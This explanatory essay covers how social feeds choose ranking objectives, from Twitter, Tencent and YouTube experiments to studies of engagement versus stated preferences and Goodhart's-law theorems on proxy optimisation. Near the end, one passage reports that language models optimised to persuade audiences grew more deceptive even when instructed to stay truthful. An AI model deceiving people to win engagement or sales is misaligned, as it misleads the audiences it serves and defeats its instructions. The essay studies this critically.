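Companies usually evaluate new weights with an A/B test. The company applies the new weights to a random group of users, keeps the old weights for another group, and compares the two groups on a set of metrics. Because users are assigned at random, the test gives good evidence of how the new weights affected the metrics. Managers still have to choose the metrics and decide how much of a loss on one they will accept for a gain on another.

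Messing found in Twitter's code that its experiment platform, Duck Duck Goose, received a suite of metrics on how tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, were doing. Twitter kept similar statistics for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans, apparently to check whether a new feature affected both parties equally. It deleted this code from the public repository soon after people noticed it. Messing points out that conservative accounts tend to share more misinformation, so a feature that reduces misinformation would affect the two lists unequally. Managers who insist on equal effects before launching anything may therefore reject such a feature even though it works.

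Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who found the weights in a README file, compared their emphasis on replies with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula. Two companies might choose similar weights because both discovered something about users, or just because they had similar business goals.

Companies can also automate the search for weights. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou as platforms that combine predictions with a hand-designed formula and then tune its parameters by computer. A common technique is Bayesian optimisation, in which the company tries several settings, fits a statistical model of how the chosen metric depends on the weights, and uses the model to pick the next settings to try. This saves a lot of guesswork, but someone has to choose the metric first.

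### Fitting the weights to later use

That metric could be how much people use the app afterwards. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system based on this idea at the Chinese internet company Tencent, for a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users.

Their ranking score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the predictions, which stops predictions with large values from drowning out the rest. Instead of using one set of weights for everybody, a neural network chooses twelve weights for each user at each request. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the state is the user's profile and her responses to the last 500 videos she watched, and the action is the list of twelve weights. The reward is

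r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ,

where each v is something the user actually did, such as minutes watched, the share of the video she played, a like or a comment.

The system learns the weights it uses to rank videos, but people set the weights in the reward. Zhang and colleagues based the reward weights on a statistical analysis of how each kind of feedback relates to the time users later spend in the app. That relationship may not be causal. People who comment a lot might have come back anyway, in which case getting other users to comment more won't make those users return.

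The training data was a fixed log of about 11 million interactions, hence the name batch reinforcement learning. A characteristic failure of learning from a fixed log is that the program can assign a wildly high value to a combination of weights nobody has tried, because the log contains nothing to correct it. TD3, a standard algorithm, overestimated values so badly that Zhang and colleagues never deployed it, for fear of harming the user experience. Their own method generates weights that resemble those in the log, alters them slightly, and picks the version with the highest estimated value. They added new data by trying random variations on some real users.

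They then ran A/B tests for a month, with weights from Bayesian optimisation as the baseline.

| Method | Time spent in app | Share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch method | +2.216% | +9.118% |
| Batch method, more reward for watch time | +2.254% | +8.877% |
| Batch method, more reward for interactions | +2.550% | +9.651% |
| TD3 with a correction for uncertainty | −0.513% | +16.061% |

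Increasing the reward for interactions raised time in the app more than increasing the reward for watch time did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions are rare but strong signals, and that a system with a high reward for watch time can simply pick longer videos. The result is better evidence than the original correlations because the experimenters changed the reward and observed the effect on later use.

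The corrected version of TD3 produced by far the largest rise in positive interactions, but people spent slightly less time in the app. Zhang and colleagues say that it performed poorly, though a user might think that finding more videos worth liking in less time is a good result. The experiment can't show which view is right, because that depends on how much an hour in the app is worth compared with a like. The paper's stated goal is "long-term user satisfaction", but both of its live metrics measure engagement.

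Facebook's Horizon, a platform for training reinforcement learning systems, logs business metrics but no rewards (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*). An engineer supplies a list of weights that turns the metrics into a reward when training starts. For a system that decides whether to send a notification, the reward counted interactions and activity and subtracted a penalty for each notification sent. With a different penalty, the same log would train a system that sends more or fewer notifications.

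### REINFORCE at YouTube

The Tencent system uses reinforcement learning to choose weights, but it can also be used to choose the items themselves, much as a Go program chooses moves. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google did this at YouTube with a catalogue of millions of videos.

In REINFORCE, the policy assigns a probability to every video. After each recommendation, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed, giving later ones less weight, and makes that recommendation more likely in proportion to the total. Chen and colleagues based rewards on measures such as clicks and watch time. According to Rawat, the system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" here means roughly the rest of the day.

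Without a realistic simulation of YouTube's users, Chen and colleagues had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which are skewed towards the items those recommenders favoured. One of their simulations has ten items, where item 1 is worth 1 point, item 2 is worth 2, and so on up to 10. The old recommender shows item 1 most often, ten times as often as item 10. If the new policy learns from the logs without correction, it ends up recommending each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. That favours items 5 and 6, while item 10 gets less than 5 per cent of the recommendations because the old system seldom showed it.

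The off-policy correction multiplies each logged example by

(probability under the new policy) ÷ (probability under the old policy).

An item that the old system rarely showed then counts for more each time it appears, and in the simulation the new policy finds item 10. When the old probability is tiny, dividing by it can give a single lucky click a huge weight, so Chen and colleagues capped the ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent. No correction can help with videos that the old systems never showed.

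The top-K part of the title deals with a different problem. A Go program makes one move at a time, but YouTube shows several videos at once. A policy that is trying to find the single best video will put nearly all its probability there, and it will learn little about what should come second. So the algorithm instead maximises the chance that a good video appears at least once in K draws. If the policy gives a video probability π, that chance is

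1 − (1 − π)ᴷ,

and each learning step gains an extra factor of K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. YouTube set K to 16. For a video with a probability of 0.001, the factor is 15.8, so a promising newcomer rises quickly. For a video that already has a probability of 0.3, the factor is 0.08. Such a video is 99.7 per cent certain to appear, and there is no point in pushing it further. The derivation assumes that at most one video in the set earns a reward and that its value doesn't depend on what appears next to it, which is a strange way to think about a page of videos but makes the calculation manageable.

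The live results were modest. The off-policy correction nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, and people viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, with no significant change in watch time. The top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, which is a lot of hours at YouTube's scale, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent. YouTube treated this as a success because watch time was its main metric.

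The system was also only one of several that nominated candidates, and a separate model still ranked them. Rawat adds that the experiments never isolated the benefit of planning ahead. The gains may have come entirely from correcting the logs and choosing better sets. If so, the statistical methods of reinforcement learning proved useful at YouTube, but there is no evidence either way about its ability to sacrifice something now for a later gain, which is what makes it so impressive in board games.

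### Replacing the formula

YouTube later applied reinforcement learning to the ranking stage, where the weighted sum normally sits. The Learned Ranking Function that Wu and colleagues describe takes in the usual predictions of user behaviour and outputs a score. It assumes that people look down the page from the top, and that at each video they click, move on to the next one, or leave. On this assumption, and if future rewards depend only on which video the user clicks, Wu and colleagues prove that the best order for a single objective comes from scoring each video by

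P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift.

The lift is the future reward if the user clicks the video minus the future reward if she leaves the page. A video with a 10 per cent chance of a click, a 10 per cent chance that the user leaves on seeing it, and a lift of 4 scores 2. A video with a 5 per cent chance of a click, a 1 per cent chance that she leaves, and a lift of 3 scores 2.5, so it is shown first. She is less likely to click the second video, but also less likely to leave before seeing anything else.

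The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", which Wu and colleagues take from earlier work at YouTube. In live tests of about a week, the first version of the system improved YouTube's metric of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent over the old formula (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Adding the model of how people look down the page raised the metric by another 0.66 per cent.

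Another test showed that ignoring what users do after they leave a page can improve results on that page while making them worse across the site. Someone who leaves YouTube's watch page, which suggests what to watch next, may come back through the home page, so the reward for leaving is not zero. When Wu and colleagues set it to zero, the watch page's contribution to the satisfaction metric rose by 0.2 per cent, but the total for all of YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent.

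YouTube has secondary objectives besides satisfaction, and its system still uses a weight to add each one to the main reward. When these weights were fixed, a routine change to the model's architecture could shift a secondary objective by 13 per cent. The system now recalculates the weights continually to keep each secondary objective above a required level, and the same change shifts it by 1.5 per cent. Engineers tune the required levels through live experiments, so they still decide how much of the main objective to give up for the others.

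### Simulated listeners

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) takes the idea further towards planning. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, mainly at AI VK in Moscow, trained a system to recommend music over a whole session. Its reward for each track is 1 if the listener likes it, plus a tenth of the share of the track she plays. One like is therefore worth ten tracks played to the end without a like. The system discounts rewards by 10 per cent for each step into the future, so a like ten tracks from now counts for about a third of a like now.

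YouTube's correction adjusted only for the current choice. Matveev and colleagues also correct for later choices by multiplying the ratios for successive tracks. The resulting weight can grow quickly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight is 1,024. They therefore limit how many ratios they multiply, and they report that using several gives a higher estimated reward than using one.

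Matveev and colleagues also trained a model to predict how listeners respond. The system uses it for something like AlphaZero's search, simulating how a session might continue after each possible track and picking the track with the highest predicted total. More simulation led to higher predicted totals. But AlphaZero's search uses the actual rules of Go, while this one relies on predictions about people, so some of the improvement may come from finding sequences whose totals the model overestimates. They evaluated everything on a public dataset of past listening and did not test the system on live listeners. Their estimates combine the listener model with reweighted logs, and the errors roughly cancel if either the model or the reweighting is accurate.

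## When what users do differs from what they want

X, Tencent and YouTube build most of their objectives from what users do. They treat a click or a finished video as evidence of what the person wants. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. If the two always matched, a company could serve its users well just by maximising engagement.

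### The case for trusting behaviour

A person who chooses to open an app, skips ten videos and watches the eleventh to the end could have spent that time on something else, so her choice is more informative than a remark for which she gives up nothing. She also knows her own tastes better than any engineer does, and a company that overrules her choices for her own good is being rather presumptuous. Every session also produces data without bothering anyone, whereas surveys produce orders of magnitude less, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. The people who answer a survey may differ from those who close it, and they may describe the person they would like to be.

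Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how useful viewers' choices are to a recommender. They fitted a model of viewing behaviour to two million Netflix users and the roughly 7,000 films and series available in the United States, then calculated what people would watch under simpler systems. Engagement would be 16 per cent lower with random recommendations, 12 per cent lower with recommendations based on popularity alone, and 4 per cent lower with matrix factorisation, the personalisation method Netflix used ten years earlier.

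The results also suggest that people don't simply watch whatever is on the screen. A user who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not, but only 6.8 per cent of that difference comes from the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. Another 51.3 per cent comes from the system choosing people who were already more likely to watch the title, and 41.9 per cent from those people responding more strongly to the recommendation.

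Five of the six authors were Netflix employees. The percentages come from a model, though its predictions of how viewers switch between titles agreed fairly well with a randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86). A bigger problem for the revealed-preference argument is that a model can predict what people will watch without showing whether they are glad they watched it. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Netflix subscribers who regularly regret the time they spend watching also have a reason to cancel, because they pay a fee that most social feeds don't charge.

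### Two selves and a bowl of chips

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. A host who judges only by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping somebody would take it away.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

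- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more to her than her alternative. Once her interest runs out, she leaves as soon as an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. If she opens the app, then,

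expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. If the net utility would be negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Consider two users, Nora and Ted, with v = 2 and W = 1 for both.

| | Nora (q = 0.9, p = 0) | Ted (q = 0.5, p = 8/9) |
|---|---|---|
| Items while interested | 10 | 2 |
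| Items after interest ends | 0 | 8 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Net utility of a session | 10 | −6 |

A company that measures session length would conclude that it serves them equally well. In fact Ted would be better off doing something else. He would like to watch two items and leave, but he can't rely on doing so, because once the app is open system 1 makes eight out of nine decisions. His real choice is between about ten items and none, so he quits altogether. (The model assumes that he can predict how a typical session will turn out. A real person might need a few bad evenings to find out, and the company would log those as successes.)

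A company can also drive away a user who starts out satisfied. This could happen to someone with Ted's q, v and W if the company's changes affected only how moreish the items are.

| p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| More than 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The company sees engagement rise with every change until the user suddenly leaves the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, when only moreishness can vary, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

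The platform in the model does harm even though its only aim is its users' welfare, because it can observe how long a session lasts but not how valuable it is. An outsider's browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data would have the same problem.

### When more engagement helps

Gripping items are often more valuable too. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, with q still at 0.5 and W at 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens sessions from two items to three and raises net utility from 2 to 3. If the company keeps raising p until sessions reach about 7.4 items, net utility falls to zero. Longer sessions in an experiment can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in net utility.

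Engagement can mislead even when content isn't moreish. For example, a repair guide might take two clips on average, each worth 3 to the viewer. If the time each clip takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere (W = 1), her net utility is 4. A padded version with ten clips worth 1.3 each gives her a net utility of 3. She watches all ten because she still wants to fix her tap, and the company records five times as much engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, as the padded guide does.

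Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which a company can safely maximise engagement: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value per item. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, v always stays within 0.05 of 2, and sessions on the best possible feed last ten items, their bound implies that maximising engagement lowers the user's net utility by at most about 1.2 out of about 10. They compare such content to salad, which a host can refill without worrying.

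Showing more suggestions gives system 2 better options, but it also makes it more likely that one of them appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a row of ten has a 65 per cent chance. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number that maximised engagement tended to be higher than the number that was best for the user. It can also be lower, because a user who fears getting sucked in may leave sooner.

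All of this shows what could happen, but it doesn't measure how moreish any real feed is. The model also simplifies by assuming that items come from the same distribution throughout, that users' tastes never change, and that system 2 is right. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect real systems to favour system 1. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more consistent from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will rely on them. This argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new data.

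### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users directly. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

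The chronological feed is a useful comparison because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however Twitter sorts them. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose their outcomes after seeing the results.

The table gives the difference that Twitter's ranking made, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

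| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Animosity towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about her own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
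| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the largest figure would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than roughly 68 per cent of those in the chronological one. Among political tweets, the difference in the author's anger was 0.75. These figures rely on readers' judgements, but the researchers got similar results for the tweets' content when the language model GPT-4 rated it.

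The ranked feed made readers feel more happy, angry, sad and anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and reduce the other three emotions. They reasoned that a company tests its system on how well it brings people back.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's system had selected to those they would have seen in a chronological feed, so behaviour was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But they liked the system's political selections less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so a manager who looked only at time spent would not have noticed the problem with political tweets.

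Milli and colleagues then tried an alternative, which they describe as exploratory because it was not in their registered plan. They picked the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the twenty or so she had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side. Giving people exactly what they ask for might therefore reinforce what they already believe. Many tweets received the same answer, and the researchers got a better result when they broke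 these ties by whether a tweet expressed animosity. Hostile content then fell sharply, and the feed did not become more one-sided.

Nobody used this feed, and it could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. Respectful tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and people don't normally rate tweets one by one as they read. The changes in feeling came right after each tweet, and longer experiments on polarization are needed to find out whether they last.

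### The cost of retraining a feed

A user who dislikes her feed could try to retrain it by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what this would take. In one example, a woman opens a music app wanting calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. System 2 decides whether to start what the app offers, and system 1 determines how long she listens. The app's algorithm maximises listening time and infers from her earlier decisions what sort of listener she is. It will keep offering the singer's songs unless she refuses them often enough.

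Refusing has a price, because she would have enjoyed the song. Suppose that a calm track is worth 10 to her and one by the singer is worth 8. If she accepts every offer, she gets 8 each time. If she turns down the first offer, she gets nothing that time and 10 each time afterwards. After five offers both approaches have earned her 40, and only from the sixth is she better off for having refused. In general, refusing is worthwhile if she plans further ahead than

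r(wanted) ÷ (r(wanted) − r(tempting)),

where r is the value of each kind of item to her. Here that is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 offers. If the singer's songs were worth 9, she would have to plan ten offers ahead, and if they were worth 5, only two. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she wants.

A listener who doesn't think that far ahead accepts the singer every time. Nothing then prompts the algorithm to change, so her losses mount with every track, whereas a more patient listener loses only a limited amount. This calculation applies when people who want calm music are too few to change what the app offers by default. If there are enough of them, the app can offer calm music from the start, which leaves the steering to people with unusual tastes.

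Shirali finds that a simple button for showing disinterest would help. Suppose clicking it takes her 1 unit of effort and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then drops from 5 offers to 3.5. She can use the button to tell the app what she wants and still play the singer's song some of the time, instead of always refusing it. The button helps more when clicking it takes less effort.

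X's "not interested" button is of this kind, but X doesn't publish its weight, so users can't tell how much effect a click has. Shirali's model, by contrast, assumes that the listener knows exactly what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm knows how every type of listener behaves. Without that knowledge, steering is probably harder than the formula suggests. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that charges per call, where an engineer wants a quick answer but the company earns more from a long conversation.

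### Twenty young adults and ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined how Americans aged 18 to 24 explain differences between what they do and what they want. One participant described liking a single conspiracy-theory post and then getting many similar posts they didn't want. Participants first had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

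The study can't show how common this gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had it, so they left out the four who didn't and interviewed 20 people. Their threshold was also low, since a participant met it by engaging with low-quality news after giving that kind of content one coin or none. Ten coins over eight posts average only 1.25 each, so one stray like could qualify someone with no strong views.

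In the interviews, participants built an ideal feed for an imaginary person, such as a politically undecided 18-year-old, from a set of 15 posts. They then compared it with the same posts sorted by their engagement on Facebook. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone". The participants' own feeds resembled that ranking even less than randomly generated feeds did. Eleven participants said a feed should offer trustworthiness or accuracy, while five mentioned entertainment.

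These feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, unlike the feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' answers. This may be partly because the stock of posts was balanced by design and almost a third of the interviewees were political independents. The task may also explain some of the difference, since it is easier to prescribe opposing views for an imaginary teenager than to request them for oneself.

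Four participants built feeds much like an engagement-driven one. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they did not know which news outlets were reliable and so ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention.

### Good intentions

Defenders of engagement can argue that surveys and coins measure what people think they should want. Someone who gives her coins to fact-checkers but reads celebrity gossip may enjoy the gossip and feel that she shouldn't, and she might find a feed based on her coins dull. Kim and colleagues accept that stated preferences may differ from people's actual preferences, which may be impossible to discover. They used coins and imaginary users partly to reduce the pressure to give admirable answers, but this also made the task less like choosing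 what to see in one's own feed.

The Twitter results count somewhat against the simplest version of this reply. People who only wanted to look good would presumably have asked for fewer attacks on their opponents, and they didn't. (Among committed partisans, though, enjoying such attacks may not look bad at all.)

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several situations in which a user who lacks self-control would behave differently from one who just has high-minded opinions about what she should read. A company could suggest a break in the feed. The break should make little difference to a user who is enjoying herself, but if only system 1 is keeping her there, she will often leave when she has a moment to think. A company could also switch on autoplay and compare how much viewing rises for different kinds of content. If people watch far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science, the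 gossip is probably more moreish.

The number of people who come back also helps show what users want, because in the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app. If a change lengthens sessions and brings more people back, the revealed-preference argument looks sound, but if sessions get longer and fewer people return, the company has probably made its feed harder to stop scrolling in a way that leaves users worse off. This test is less reliable in practice, since people also open apps out of habit or because their friends are there, and a video embedded in another site can reach them without their deciding to open the app.

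Surveys can help even if a company never uses them to rank content. The company could ask people how satisfied they are just after a session and compare their answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. People also have less room for wishful thinking when they describe the last half-hour than when they describe an ideal feed.

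The most direct test would be to give a random group of users a feed based on their stated preferences for several months, then let them choose between it and their old one at a moment when they aren't scrolling. If most went back, their stated preferences were largely aspirational. If most kept the new feed even though they spent less time on it, engagement had been a misleading measure of what they wanted. Neither Milli and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran such a trial, and one trial would not settle the question for every feed, because the answer can change with the content and even the time of day. Shirali's listener wants calm music at work, but in the evening she may want to hear the singer for hours, and then her listening time is a good guide to what she wants.

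## What happens when an incomplete objective is maximised

Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it the target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, some much more harmful than others.

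### Four ways a measure can fail

Regressional failure is the mildest. Suppose a company estimates how much a reader will value each post, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The posts at the top of the ranking are then partly the best ones and partly the luckiest ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the shortfall. If values and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero,

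expected true value = estimate × Var(value) ÷ (Var(value) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, a post with an estimate of 4 is worth 2 on average. That is still more than the average worth of a post with an estimate of 3, so ranking by the estimate does no harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for the error with Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking each estimate towards the average. This changes the order only when some estimates are noisier than others, for example because one post has had ten views and another ten thousand.

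El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of hard optimisation depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. If huge gaps occur occasionally, pushing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. A feed that searches millions of posts for the highest score can easily find posts with such gaps.

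Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common outputs and a rare one, each scored as 0.6 times its quality plus 0.4 times something irrelevant. Here is a version for posts, with shock value as the irrelevant part and invented marks.

| Post | Share of all posts | Quality | Shock value | Score |
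|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Bait | 2% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

In a random sample of posts, the correlation between score and quality is nearly 0.9, which would satisfy most analysts, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring posts shows only bait. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it gets stronger.

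Causal failure happens when someone intervenes to change a measure instead of selecting among existing items. For example, people who write many replies on an app may also enjoy it most. If the company adds a button that posts a ready-made reply with one tap, replies will go up, but there is no reason to expect people to enjoy the app more.

In adversarial failure, other people respond to the measure to further their own goals, as when publishers write posts that beg for replies. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that this category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure hardly seems to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is fair, since a company that suffers only from regressional failure still gains, though less than it expected.

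### A model with a resource limit

An objective can also measure everything it mentions perfectly and simply leave other things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case with a model that has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of L attributes that people care about. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- True value U is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.
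- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also goes up with every attribute. C represents a limited resource, and more of anything uses more of it.
- The proxy mentions only J of the attributes, with J less than L. It is continuous and goes up with each attribute it mentions.

The system starts from some feasible state and gradually changes it, staying within the limit, until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

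By Theorem 1, if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be a perfectly acceptable level. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which things get as bad as you like. Choose any level of true value u, however low, and consider all the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u. Suppose that for every u this set is compact, which means here that it includes its own boundary and that no attribute can run off to infinity within it. Then for any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, if the floor of that attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually pushes true value below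 u. (If the proxy fluctuates on its way up, true value may recover for a while, but it keeps falling below u again.)

The proof resembles the first one. Because the set is compact, some state has the highest proxy among those worth at least u. The low floor guarantees that the omitted attribute can be lowered a little from its level in that state. Spending the freed resource on a mentioned attribute then raises the proxy above its value in any state worth at least u, so a system that maximises the proxy must end up in a state worth less than u.

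The theorem also holds in reverse. If the set of states with true value at least u is not compact for some u, an attribute can grow or shrink without limit while true value stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that keeps rising as this happens, so maximising a proxy is no longer guaranteed to cause harm.

### A feed worth 18 points

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a cap that represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

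Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the feed starts in roughly chronological order, with low revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. Optimisation could then proceed as follows.

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
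| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Midway, the company has doubled its proxy and reached the highest true value that the limit allows. Every trial so far would have counted as a success even if the company had somehow measured true value. It could not tell from those results that the next four points on the proxy will reduce true value by almost six points. Early success is therefore weak evidence about later results.

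This happens because the higher an attribute already is, the more of the resource it takes to raise it further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of resource, which in this example is 1 ÷ (2 × its level). Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1. In the late state, revenue's is 0.07 and diversity's is 0.5, so moving a little of the resource from diversity to revenue loses seven times as much true value as it gains. From there to the end, the proxy rises by 1 per cent and true value falls by 12 per cent.

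Adding a third attribute to the proxy helps, but the feed still ends up worth less than the one the designers started with. If they found a way to measure diversity, the system would end with about 5.77 each for revenue, quality and diversity and nothing for well-being, and that feed is worth 17.3.

The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below 0. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require attributes that can fall much further. The worst possible outcome is much worse for a feed that can help to start a riot than for one that can only bore people.

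### Do real feeds meet the conditions?

The model assumes that attributes compete for a resource, but competition matters only once the system is close to that resource's limit. A badly run feed can improve every attribute at once. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models such a case. In it, more precise recommendations replace ones that wasted space and send people to titles they value more than the popular default, which raises both engagement and user value.

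*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes experiments that optimised language models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media, without rewarding truthfulness. Performance improved modestly, while deception and disinformation increased disproportionately, even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

The theorems also assume that one fixed proxy is pushed all the way to its limit, which no platform does. Twitter changed its weights within days of publishing them, and YouTube keeps its secondary objectives above required levels. In the example, if the system keeps revenue equal to quality and diversity equal to well-being after the midpoint, true value stays above its starting level until the proxy reaches about 13.4, 91 per cent of the way to its limit. A company that stopped before then would have done some good, which is a good reason not to read Theorem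 2 as a forecast. But a company that can't tell how far it has pushed the proxy could still go past that point, and a better optimiser gets further in the same time.

Omitted goods might also be protected because the measured ones depend on them. If users leave and revenue disappears whenever well-being drops below 3, the system has to keep well-being at 3. It then ends at about (6.75, 6.75, 0, 3), which is worth 16.5 instead of 14.1. This helps, but it protects well-being only enough to keep users from leaving, and it does not protect diversity.

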